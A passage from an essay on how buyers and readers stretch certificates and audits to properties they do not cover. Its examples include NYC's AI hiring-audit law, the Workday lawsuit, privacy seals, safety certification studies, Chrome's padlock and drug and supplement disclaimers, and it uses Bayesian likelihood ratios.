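The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in the latest official review, published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

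The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement, though they are mostly summarizing a public document here.

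Enforcement may soon become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to the law firm's clients, describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. Stricter enforcement should produce more and better audits for sex and race bias, but it would not extend them to age or disability.

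### Workday's certificates and the Mobley case

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software includes a claim of age discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued Workday, one of the largest American providers of human resources software, in 2023. He says employers using its software turned him down for more than 100 positions, and he alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined the case.

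In 2025, while the suit was pending, Workday announced that it had received ISO 42001 certification, which concerns how an organization manages AI, and an outside assessment against NIST's framework for managing AI risks. A company that manages AI well should be more likely to test its software for discrimination. But neither attestation provides the selection rates, preferably for each position, that would show whether applicants over 40 got through Workday's screening less often than younger ones.

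According to Dunham, the judge had ruled by June 2026 that Workday could count as an employer under federal discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. The judge was then considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law. The federal ruling was about who can be held responsible for the screening, and did not establish that the screening was discriminatory.

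Workday's announcement is not evidence that anyone, in court or outside it, has treated the certificates as proof that its software doesn't discriminate. The case shows where a wrong-property error could occur, but it is not an established example of one. If Workday cited the certificates in its defense, their relevance would depend on the claim. They could help show that the company had procedures for managing AI risks, but they would provide little evidence of how often its software rejected older applicants.

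### Privacy and equal treatment

In its 2021 announcement, HireVue also connected fairness with privacy. It said it followed best practices in industrial psychology and data privacy "so that our assessments meet the strict standards of fairness" set by bodies such as the federal employment regulator. Good practice in industrial psychology includes testing for adverse impact, but good privacy practice doesn't show that an assessment is fair. A company can tell applicants what it collects, obtain their consent, guard the data and delete it on time while its software still scores one group lower than another.

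Collecting less sensitive data doesn't solve this. The pymetrics games measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed and did not overtly include demographic information, but Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact by race. Software can disadvantage a group without data on who belongs to it, if the traits it scores highly are more common in other groups.

An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. Of the New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how much these gaps could change the results. If *n* members of a group applied, *s* of them were selected, and *x* other applicants gave no demographic information, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

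Suppose 100 applicants say they are Black and the software selects 50 of them. The most-selected group has a selection rate of 55%, so the auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 40 applicants didn't state their race. If all 40 were Black and the software rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 50 ÷ 140, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.65. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.17.

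Under these assumptions, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge are extreme, 70% of the impact ratios they examined could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure would drop to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a published audit.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on ethnic origin and health. A company that avoids collecting this data may be unable to detect a disparity. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

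Demographic data may be missing for reasons other than privacy law, and there is no evidence that privacy law explains the gaps in New York. Applicants may prefer not to answer. Each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask about demographics, and only about 40% of applicants in the data reported their race. ORCAA found that disability and religion were often missing from HireVue's data because employers hadn't collected them.

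## Does holding one certificate make another good property more likely?

A security certificate might make it a little more likely that a payroll provider calculates wages correctly, but it doesn't prove that the provider does. A buyer who concludes only that correct wages are a little more likely avoids the wrong-property error if accurate providers hold the certificate more often than inaccurate ones do.

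### How far a certificate should move a buyer

Suppose a buyer is choosing among 200 payroll providers, half of which calculate wages accurately. A security certificate is held by 80 of the 100 accurate providers and 60 of the 100 inaccurate ones. If the buyer insists on the certificate, 140 providers remain, and 80 of them (57%) are accurate, compared with 50% of the original 200.

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, gives the general calculation. If B is the property the buyer cares about:

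odds of B after seeing the certificate = odds of B before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = share of organizations with B that hold the certificate ÷ share of organizations without B that hold it

Here the likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, so even odds become 1.33 to 1. If the two rates were swapped, the ratio would be 0.75, and the buyer's confidence should fall from 50% to 43%. If the ratio is exactly 1, the certificate is not evidence about B either way. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the same condition for seals of approval on websites, showing that a seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones.

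For the buyer's confidence that a provider is accurate to rise from 50% to 90%, accurate providers would have to be nine times as likely as inaccurate ones to hold the certificate. This would be true if, for example, 90% of accurate providers and 10% of inaccurate ones held it. Few certificates are likely to separate companies that sharply on a property nobody tested.

The lack of a certificate can be more informative than the certificate. In the original example, only 20 of the 60 providers without a certificate are accurate, so a buyer who learns that a provider lacks one should lower their estimate of the chance that it is accurate from 50% to 33%.

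Additional certificates are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. If three certificates each had a ratio of 1.33 and were independent among both accurate and inaccurate providers, together they would raise the buyer's estimate that a provider is accurate from 50% to 70%. But a company with a diligent compliance department may get all three for the same reason, in which case the second and third add very little.

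### Why a certificate can count against its holder

The usual argument for a ratio above 1 is that a company that keeps records, assigns responsibility and follows up on mistakes in one department probably does so in others.

However, a company holds a certificate only if it applied and passed, and a good property can make one of these steps more likely and the other less likely. Suppose 50% of accurate payroll providers apply for a certificate, and 70% of inaccurate ones do, because they have more trouble winning customers. If the auditor tests wage calculations and passes 90% of the accurate applicants and 20% of the inaccurate ones, then 45% of accurate providers and 14% of inaccurate ones end up certified, so accurate providers are 3.2 times as likely to hold the certificate. If the auditor tests only security and passes 90% of both groups, then 45% of accurate providers and 63% of inaccurate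 ones end up certified, so accurate providers are only 0.71 times as likely to hold it.

Even if the second auditor did excellent work, the audit did not remove the inaccurate providers, so their greater eagerness to apply determined the result. Economists call this adverse selection. It is a particular danger when readers treat a certificate as evidence of a property it doesn't cover, because the audit screens for that property only by accident. Where the law requires an assessment, as it did for PIP's breast implants, every lawful seller has to apply, so readers can't infer anything about a seller from the fact that it applied.

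Edelman (2006) explained in a blog post that a dubious website would want a seal because visitors have seen it on dozens of legitimate sites and relax when they see it again. He added that an issuer who earns a fee for each certificate, and nothing for a rejection, has little reason to write tough rules.

Work on one property can also take money away from another. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) found that injury rates at American workplaces rose when their companies' cash flow fell, especially at companies with a lot of debt. They concluded that companies short of money cut spending on safety. A company that stretches its budget to pay for a certificate could do the same, although the study looked at finances in general and didn't test the effect of certificates.

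### ISO 9001 and injured workers

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tested whether fewer workers get hurt after a company adopts ISO 9001. Among nearly 1,000 companies in California, they matched those that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't and compared them afterward. Injury rates declined slightly among the adopters.

ISO 9001 could plausibly reduce injuries, because a company that writes down how each job is done may notice that a step is dangerous. But matching only removes differences that researchers can observe. A new plant manager might introduce ISO 9001 and also require goggles, and the injury rate would then fall without the standard having caused it.

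The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business than the matched companies. A buyer could therefore have inferred more from the certificate about a supplier's survival than about its workers' safety. The standard covers neither property, and the strength of each inference has to be measured separately.

### When the certificate is about the right property

A safety management certificate should be a better guide to injuries than a quality management certificate. OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was the main international standard for managing health and safety at work. But a speaker for the certification company LRQA says in the company's *The Future in Focus* that a certified organization need not have achieved any particular level of safety.

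Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the largest certification bodies with US government injury data for individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought safety management certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. After certification, the number of cases fell by a further 20% relative to matched workplaces without the certificate, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24%.

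The researchers got the second figure from a difference-in-differences comparison. If cases fell from 10 to 7 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at matched workplaces, the estimated effect of certification would be the extra drop of 2 cases. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any trend they share, but not the effect of something else that changed at the certified workplaces at the same time, such as the new plant manager.

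Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, also found better safety after certification in a sample of 211 listed American manufacturers. Sales growth, productivity and profitability improved too. This is consistent with good management improving both safety and business results, but also with companies getting certified when business is about to pick up.

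The Spanish evidence is much weaker. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

In this simple comparison, only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and certified companies did worse. After the researchers allowed for sector and size, certified companies had significantly fewer minor accidents, but certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between companies.

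The alarming fatality figures probably deserve little weight. They average each company's own rate, so one death at a ten-person company enters as 100 per 1,000 workers. The excess was concentrated in extractive and manufacturing industries, where about 170 of the surveyed companies were certified and averaged 2.1 deaths per 1,000 workers. Three or four deaths at ten-person companies would produce that average.

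Certification was more common in sectors with more accidents. In construction, 45% of companies were certified and there were 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, the figures were 29% and 18. Yet within construction, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, while uncertified companies had 186. Certified builders were also larger, and larger companies tended to have fewer minor accidents, so certification doesn't explain the whole difference.

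Certification alone would have been some reason to suspect that a Spanish company did dangerous work, but someone choosing between two builders would have had some reason to prefer the certified one. The American researchers found that the certificate attracted safer workplaces, while the Spanish researchers suspected the opposite, perhaps because the Americans compared each workplace with similar ones. A likelihood ratio applies only to a particular pool of companies, so the buyer should use the pool that the supplier is competing in.

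BSI, which published OHSAS 18001 and sells certification, was less cautious about the American study. In its report on a webinar with Toffel, BSI said that it had always been hard to tell whether a safety standard benefits "the growth and development of an organisation as a whole", and that the research conclusively proved it does. The study measured injuries and illnesses, so BSI was treating evidence about safety as proof of a benefit to the whole organisation.

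### Privacy seals and untrustworthy websites

In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy practices. Its rules required a site to disclose what information it collected and how it used that information, and to join a process for handling complaints. The rules did not restrict which programs the site offered for download or how much email it sent.

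Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that used robots to test websites. The robots entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. They also installed downloadable programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Signing up at Maxmoolah.com, a site on TRUSTe's list that offered "free" gifts, brought 485 emails a week.

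Among roughly half a million of the most popular websites, he found:

| | With TRUSTe seal | Without TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Seeing the seal should therefore have lowered a visitor's confidence that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. The site was still very probably trustworthy, because most popular sites were. A visitor who started at 50% should have dropped to 31%.

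When Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, TRUSTe's seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. The narrower comparison addresses the possible objection that TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had named was on its list by mistake and had never been certified, though removing one site from a count of 50 changes little. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

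TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor measured something other than privacy. Edelman acknowledged this but thought it didn't matter because visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practices. His result is therefore best read as showing what happens when people use a privacy seal to judge the risk of spam and spyware. It doesn't show that TRUSTe's members broke their privacy promises more often than other sites.

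TRUSTe also defended its rigor by saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. But the other 88% passed, so the makeup of the membership depended heavily on who applied. The membership seems to have changed over the years. Edelman counted none of the 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He had no ratings from the earlier years, so he had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

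His explanation is that reputable companies founded TRUSTe, partly to head off government regulation of online privacy, and that less reputable ones joined later to benefit from the founders' reputation. The same could happen to any certificate that buyers find useful. Once a contract depends on it, companies that would not otherwise have sought it will get it, and the likelihood ratio that made it useful will fall toward 1 or below.

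BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, offered a rival seal that did better. It evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, for a ratio of about 2.4. That ratio is fragile because two more untrustworthy sites would have cut it to about 1.5, and Edelman found no statistically significant benefit in any regression. The program was also slow and small, and it eventually closed to new applicants.

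### Security certificates, audits and breaches

For ISO 27001 and SOC 2, the most useful study would compare data breaches, or billing errors, at companies with and without the attestation. Research on ISO 27001 has often looked at share prices instead. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found a statistically significant rise in share prices, while other research has found no reaction. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and a certificate can win a company new contracts without making its data safer. Investors can also misread what a certificate covers.

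The best evidence linking accounts and security points in the direction SAS 70's customers had assumed. In *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, Liu (2025) asked whether better audits of companies' accounts led to fewer breaches. Because a company that can afford a better auditor can also afford better security, Liu looked for cases where an auditor improved for reasons unrelated to the client.

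One such occasion was the auditor's first inspection by the PCAOB, which checks how auditors test their clients' computer controls. In Liu's 2023 draft, the clients of inspected auditors became 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year than the clients of auditors still awaiting inspection. The difference was about a fifth of the average rate but significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually apply. The other occasion was a breach at one of the auditor's clients, which the auditor might learn from. The auditor's clients in other states then became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a breach, a drop of about 40%.

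Liu attributed the effect to controls that protect both accounts and customer data. For example, an auditor checking whether an outsider could alter the sales ledger may find a weakness in a password system that also protects customers' addresses. The effect was larger at companies with more integrated computer systems, which is consistent with this explanation.

Liu's finding doesn't justify NetSuite's claim that a SAS 70 report meant customer data was "safely stored". Liu studied improvements in the quality of audits that public companies must have anyway, not the difference between companies with and without a report. Better audits lowered a small risk but didn't remove it.

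### When a buyer can use the inference

A certificate that does nothing for safety can still help a buyer find safer factories, if safer factories are more likely to seek it. Whether certification itself improves safety matters to a factory deciding whether to get certified, and to a customer deciding whether to require it of all its suppliers. Once every supplier has to be certified, the certificate no longer distinguishes the safer ones, and the only benefit left is any improvement that certification itself causes.

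The inference is most defensible when the buyer can name a control that both properties depend on. For the payroll provider, software change management may be one, since an untested update can open a security hole or break a formula. But change management doesn't help if the formula was wrong from the start. It is hard to name any control that Celsius's server security and lending had in common.

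Even with a good reason and a favorable study, a buyer should use the certificate only for small decisions, such as which of 20 providers to call first. A likelihood ratio of 1.33 is too weak to replace a direct test when one is available. Suppose the buyer picks 50 old payslips at random, already checked by hand, and asks the provider to recalculate them. If an inaccurate provider gets one payslip in ten wrong, its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. An accurate provider passes every time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is nearly 200. A pass would therefore raise the probability that the provider is accurate from 57%, the buyer's estimate after seeing the certificate, to above 99%.

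## Why do readers stretch certificates, and do warnings stop them?

A buyer could use old payslips to check in an afternoon whether a payroll provider calculates wages correctly, yet many buyers look only at the security certificate. Psychologists have looked for explanations in how people form impressions, and sociologists in how organizations protect themselves. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A warning may correct a mistaken impression, but it does little when the buyer only needed a document to keep on record.

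### Judging one quality by another

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence and leadership. He called this the halo effect. A security certificate can have the same effect if a reader impressed by a company's security assumes that its accounts are also in order.

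Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick argued in 2002 that people who face a difficult question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. Judging whether a provider looks like a careful company is much easier than judging whether it will get 3,000 people's wages right every month, and a certificate helps with the easier question.

Conversation makes the problem worse, because listeners expect an answer to be relevant to the question. When the BBC asked about scrutiny of Horizon and the Post Office mentioned ISO 27001, a listener could reasonably assume that the standard had something to do with the missing money.

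Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), in *The “organic” path to obesity*, considered all of these as reasons why shoppers might misread "organic", which concerns how food is produced, not how many calories it contains. They showed 114 University of Michigan students a nutrition label for Oreo cookies. Of these students, 72 saw the cookies described as "made with organic flour and sugar", and the other 42 saw the label for ordinary Oreos. Both labels listed 160 calories for two cookies, and the instructions pointed this out.

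The students then rated the cookies' calories against those of other brands on a scale from 1 (fewer) to 7 (more). Ordinary Oreos averaged 5.17 and organic ones 3.94, a large difference for such experiments. The students also thought it was fine to eat the organic cookies more often. According to the University of Michigan's *Organic food misperceptions can sabotage diet and weight-loss*, 38% thought the organic cookies had fewer calories than competing brands, while 12% thought so of the ordinary ones.

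The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average student didn't think organic Oreos were low in calories. Students suspected ordinary Oreos of being more fattening than other cookies, and the word "organic" removed that suspicion. The question compared Oreos with other brands, whose calories the students hadn't seen, so their answers didn't contradict the label. They had to guess, as readers of certificates often do.

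In a second experiment, 214 students read about Susie, who wanted to lose weight and was thinking of skipping her evening run. They rated how acceptable this was on a seven-point scale, and the average was 5.42 if she had chosen an organic dessert and 4.99 if she had chosen a conventional one. That difference is small and only just reached statistical significance. Oddly, students were no more lenient when she had skipped dessert altogether (5.37) than when she had chosen the organic one.

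The experiments can't show which mechanism was at work. If it was a halo, the effect should be strongest among people who admire organic farming. Students with stronger environmental views did show a larger effect in their judgments of calories, but not of how often to eat the cookies or whether Susie could skip her run. Schwarz and colleagues later found that claims about fair treatment of workers also made food seem lower in calories, according to The University Record's *Consumers mistake fair-trade foods for lower-calorie*.

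Such inferences have limits. Schuldt and Schwarz cite earlier research in which a "no cholesterol" claim led people to think that margarine was lower in fat, but did not change their views on more remote matters such as cancer risk. If certificates work similarly, readers would probably stretch a security certificate to privacy or reliability more readily than to solvency.

### The padlock in the browser

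For years, web browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, which encrypts data sent between the browser and the site. The padlock meant that an eavesdropper couldn't read or alter the data, but not that the site's owner was honest, since fraudsters can use HTTPS too.

In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the browser's padlock meant, letting them choose several answers. Of these users, 70% chose the correct answer, that the connection was secure, but 74% chose "the website is secure", and 51% thought it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected just a secure connection. Another 59% expected other protections as well, and 30% expected only other protections, such as protection against phishing (sites that impersonate real ones to steal passwords).

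The 11% figure may exaggerate the confusion, because "the website is secure" is vague enough that someone who understood encryption might have chosen it. The 30% who left out the correct answer are stronger evidence of confusion.

Earlier in the survey, the same people had looked at a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. The shop was always the same, but the icon beside its address varied:

| Icon | Would probably continue with the order | Clicked there to learn more about the shop |
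|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 50% |
| A neutral "tune" icon, resembling sliders | 53% | 40% |
| None | 50% | 16% (on the empty space) |

Understanding the padlock helped somewhat. Among people who mentioned it when judging the shop, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. The purchase was imaginary, and the survey had told people to think about trust. Even so, fewer than half of those who saw the padlock mentioned it, and most people judged the shop by its appearance and content.

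The researchers then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which stated that the "connection is secure". People felt more confident about the shop after seeing the panel, whether or not they had noticed the padlock. The researchers took this as a reason to put security information in the panel, where it could be more precise. But an encrypted connection is little reason to trust a shop, so people may have stretched the panel's precise statement much as they had stretched the padlock.

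Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that it would replace the padlock. Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* reported that the tune icon would replace the padlock from Chrome version 117. Google had redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, and the 11% result came from research five years later, in 2021.

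By 2023, more than 95% of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows used HTTPS, and so did nearly all phishing sites. The padlock therefore barely helped users tell honest sites from dishonest ones, and Google lost little by removing it. But removing a security certificate is a poor option if it still distinguishes companies with good security from those without it.

A label for AI systems could create a similar problem. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label showing that auditors had found an AI system trustworthy. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but were more doubtful that it could settle how well a system performed.

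That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests people can keep different properties apart when asked to discuss a label at length. But the study measured whether a label raised trust, not whether that trust extended to things the auditors hadn't examined. More trust is an improvement only if the audit justifies it, and "trustworthy" is a very broad word for a certifier to use.

### When a buyer only needs the document

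Halo effects explain the behavior of a hurried shopper better than that of a purchasing department with lawyers and three weeks to decide. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be confused. In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, they argued that organizations adopt practices outsiders consider proper because this brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. To protect the appearance, organizations keep these practices loosely connected to the daily work and avoid inspecting that work too closely.

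Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He thought auditors were increasingly checking an organization's own systems of control instead of the work itself, and that this could reassure people without telling them much. His description fits management system standards such as ISO 9001 well.

A purchasing form can produce the wrong-property error even if everyone who fills it in understands the certificate. Suppose a form has a box marked "SOC 2 report: yes/no". The employee who ticks "yes" may know that the report covers only security, but a colleague who reads the form a year later can't tell from the tick whether the auditor also examined processing integrity. SAS 70 spread in much this way, when companies added it to their checklists for providers.

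The full report would settle the matter, but it is often confidential or too long to be useful. Official reviews of new drugs in the United States are public and, according to *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013), always include the main trial data. But they typically run to hundreds of pages and are poorly organized and poorly summarized, so even doctors can hardly use them. Doctors rely instead on a label that the manufacturer writes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves.

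Caveats in a review can disappear before they reach the people who rely on it. The leader of the FDA team that reviewed the sleeping pill Rozerem wrote that its effect was of "marginal clinical significance", but the label omitted this. Similarly, the summary that the Post Office's risk committee received left out Deloitte's finding that nobody had independently tested how Horizon processed transactions.

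Sellers have reasons to keep a label short. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, revised its advice on environmental marketing, an organization that certifies forest products asked it to allow "short forms" of well-known seals. The FTC's *Statement of Basis and Purpose* also records a home certifier's complaint that it assesses more than 85 building practices and can't list them all where a house is sold. Space is limited, but sellers also benefit when a short label leads customers to think the assessor examined more than it did. NetSuite and HireVue could have benefited in this way.

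Employees also gain from relying on a certificate. If a certified supplier fails, the employee who chose it can point to the certificate and show that they followed the procedure, while one who dismissed the certificate as irrelevant and ran their own test has taken personal responsibility for the result.

The known cases give this theory some support. Clients seemed to want SAS 70 reports mainly to show their executives, and campaigners say clothing brands used factory audits to avoid liability. But most of this evidence is testimony about other people's motives, and none of it measures how many buyers open the reports they collect.

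Some evidence also counts against the strongest form of the theory, that certification is only for show. Injuries fell at American workplaces after safety certification, compared with similar uncertified workplaces. Some SAS 70 customers also wrote to their providers to ask which standard lay behind the audit, which they would not have done if they only wanted to tick a box.

When a buyer only needs a document, it is better to change the purchasing form than the certificate. The form could require the employee to list which of the buyer's own risks the auditor tested, or to write "none". The gap would then be on record, and a manager who approved the purchase could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned it.

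### Disclaimers that failed and explanations that worked

Since 1994, American law has let companies make some health claims for dietary supplements without the FDA's approval. Most of these products carry a small-print notice: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration." It also states that the product isn't intended to treat or prevent any disease.

Readers mostly ignore the disclaimer on supplements. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* summarizes a review of 11 studies, which found that consumers wrongly believed the government vouched for the safety and effectiveness of supplements. According to MM+M, a trade publication on medical marketing, people who saw the disclaimer and people in control groups thought a supplement was equally safe, and many who saw it dismissed it as legal protection for the company. FDA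 approval did make products seem safer, so people cared about the agency's judgment, but the disclaimer didn't make them worry when that judgment was missing.

A disclaimer can even do harm. Green and Armstrong (2012), in *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising*, reviewed experiments on government-mandated disclaimers and found no evidence that they benefit consumers. They also ran an experiment with advertisements for two dentists, only one of whom had credentials in dental implants. People who saw a mandated disclaimer about the credentials were more likely to recommend the dentist without them. The review is weaker evidence about disclaimers that certifiers write voluntarily and test on readers first.

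The results were better when researchers explained a specific gap in the evidence. Schwartz and Woloshin's *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products* describes a randomized trial they published in 2011, using a national sample of American adults. FDA approval means that the agency believes a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, but about 40% of the public mistakenly thought that it approves only extremely effective drugs or only drugs without serious side effects.

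In one part of the trial, people imagined that they had vascular disease and could choose between two free drugs with the same side effects. Both drugs lowered cholesterol, but only one was known to reduce heart attacks. Some participants also read an explanation of the other drug: "It is not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer." Of those who read the explanation, 71% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who didn't.

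The other choice was between an older drug and a new one with the same known benefits and harms. Among people given no explanation, 66% chose the new drug, compared with 47% of those who had read that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people use a new drug.

In both cases, the explanation changed the decisions of about three in ten people who would otherwise have made the worse choice (12 of 41 and 19 of 66). That is a good result for one or two sentences, but most of those people still made the worse choice. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* quotes the conclusion that explanations without advice worked as well as those that told people what to do.

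The supplement notice didn't work because it appears on most supplements, so it doesn't help a shopper choose between two bottles. It also describes a step that the FDA didn't take, and shoppers have to work out why that matters. The trial's explanations worked because they described what was unknown about one particular drug, in terms of what a patient wants from it, and because a drug with better evidence was available beside it.

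This comparison is suggestive at best, because the studies didn't test the two kinds of wording against each other. People in the trial also read the explanation without distractions just before answering a question about it, while a shopper may never read the back of the bottle. Misunderstandings about approval also persist. *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty*, published in 2026, reports that some cancer patients interviewed took approval to mean that a drug "helps most people" or is better than the usual treatment.

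If the pattern holds for certificates, BARR's disclaimer on the law firm's certificate, which offers the information "as is", should help readers about as much as the supplement notice did. A payroll provider's customers would learn more from a sentence such as "The auditor did not test whether the software calculates wages correctly."

Schwartz and Woloshin also developed a way to give readers the missing information instead of warning them that it is missing. Their Drug Facts Box is a one-page summary with a table showing how often each benefit and side effect occurred with and without the drug. They report that most consumers understood it and that it improved decisions in national randomized trials. They had a financial interest as founders and shareholders of a company, Informulary. The approach also works only if somebody has collected the data. Nobody could have filled in such a table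 for Horizon's accuracy in 2014, but the empty cells would have shown readers that the data were missing.

### The American rule on environmental seals

The FTC has done more than most regulators to address labels that people stretch. Its Green Guides tell companies how to avoid misleading customers with environmental claims. The guides are not binding law, so the agency must still prove in each case that a claim was deceptive.

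Before the 2012 revision, the FTC commissioned a study in which 3,777 people judged environmental claims about wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring. About half of those who saw "green" or "eco-friendly" inferred specific benefits the claim hadn't mentioned, and 27% concluded that the product did no harm to the environment. The researchers had subtracted the share who drew the same conclusions from the words "new and improved", to allow for people who agree with anything.

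The researchers first asked what the claim meant without offering any options, and 53% of respondents volunteered at least one specific environmental characteristic. This counters a critic's objection that the survey had suggested the benefits to people by listing them. The most common error may have been to assume recycled content, which a third of those who saw "green" or "eco-friendly" said the term suggested.

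When a claim named a particular benefit, the word "green" led people to infer much less beyond it. People who saw "green - made with recycled materials" were only 8 percent more likely to infer unstated benefits than people who saw "made with recycled materials" alone.

The federal rule on seals applies the same idea. According to *Certifications and seals of approval*, in the eCFR, an environmental seal that doesn't make clear what it is based on probably suggests that the product is good for the environment in general. Hardly any company can prove that, so companies shouldn't use such a seal without clear and prominent wording that limits it to specific benefits.

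In one of the rule's examples, a product's label shows a globe and the name "EarthSmart". The certifier is independent and competent, and the product meets its standard for chemical emissions but has no other environmental benefit. The seal would still be deceptive on its own, but it would be acceptable if it read "EarthSmart Certified for reduced chemical emissions during product usage". In another example, a lighting company displays the seal of a building association it belongs to, and has to add that the association hasn't evaluated the product.

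The rule also makes the seller responsible for what customers reasonably conclude from a seal, even when an outside body awarded it. The FTC won't let a company fix a misleading label by posting a correction on its website, because many shoppers wouldn't see the correction before buying. In 2011 only 35% of American adults had a smartphone. Far more do now, but a shopper who already feels reassured has little reason to look up the correction.

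By this standard, "ISO 27001 certified" would be a poor label, because a layperson can't tell from the number that it concerns information security. "Certified for information security management" would be better. But the Green Guides don't require this, because they cover only environmental claims.

The research behind the rule has a large gap because the FTC tested words but not seals. It said seals vary so much in design that testing one would reveal little about the others. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs its own labeling program, suggested that people might see a seal as proof that a product had met a particular standard, and proposed a study to find out. If the EPA was right, the misunderstanding that the rule is meant to correct may be less common with seals than with the word "green".

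Another of the rule's examples somewhat resembles the supplement notice. If a certifier has assessed 35 attributes, the seal may carry the statement that "virtually all products impact the environment", which applies equally to products without the seal, and direct readers to a website for the list of attributes. The FTC thought this notice would probably keep people from concluding that the product was harmless, but cited no test of the wording.

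### Are professional buyers any different?

The participants in these experiments were students, internet users, patients and shoppers, but certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are mostly for professionals, who may know more and have more time. In comments to the FTC, a green cleaning group asked for a different standard for claims aimed at professionals. It said that commercial buyers of cleaning products receive training and spend days on research, while a household shopper may decide in under five seconds.

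The agency replied that it already judges a claim by how it affects a reasonable member of the target audience. The Green Guides apply to sales between businesses, but most of their examples are based on how individual consumers read claims. Another commenter had suggested collecting evidence on how business buyers read such claims, which would have been more useful than either side's assumptions.

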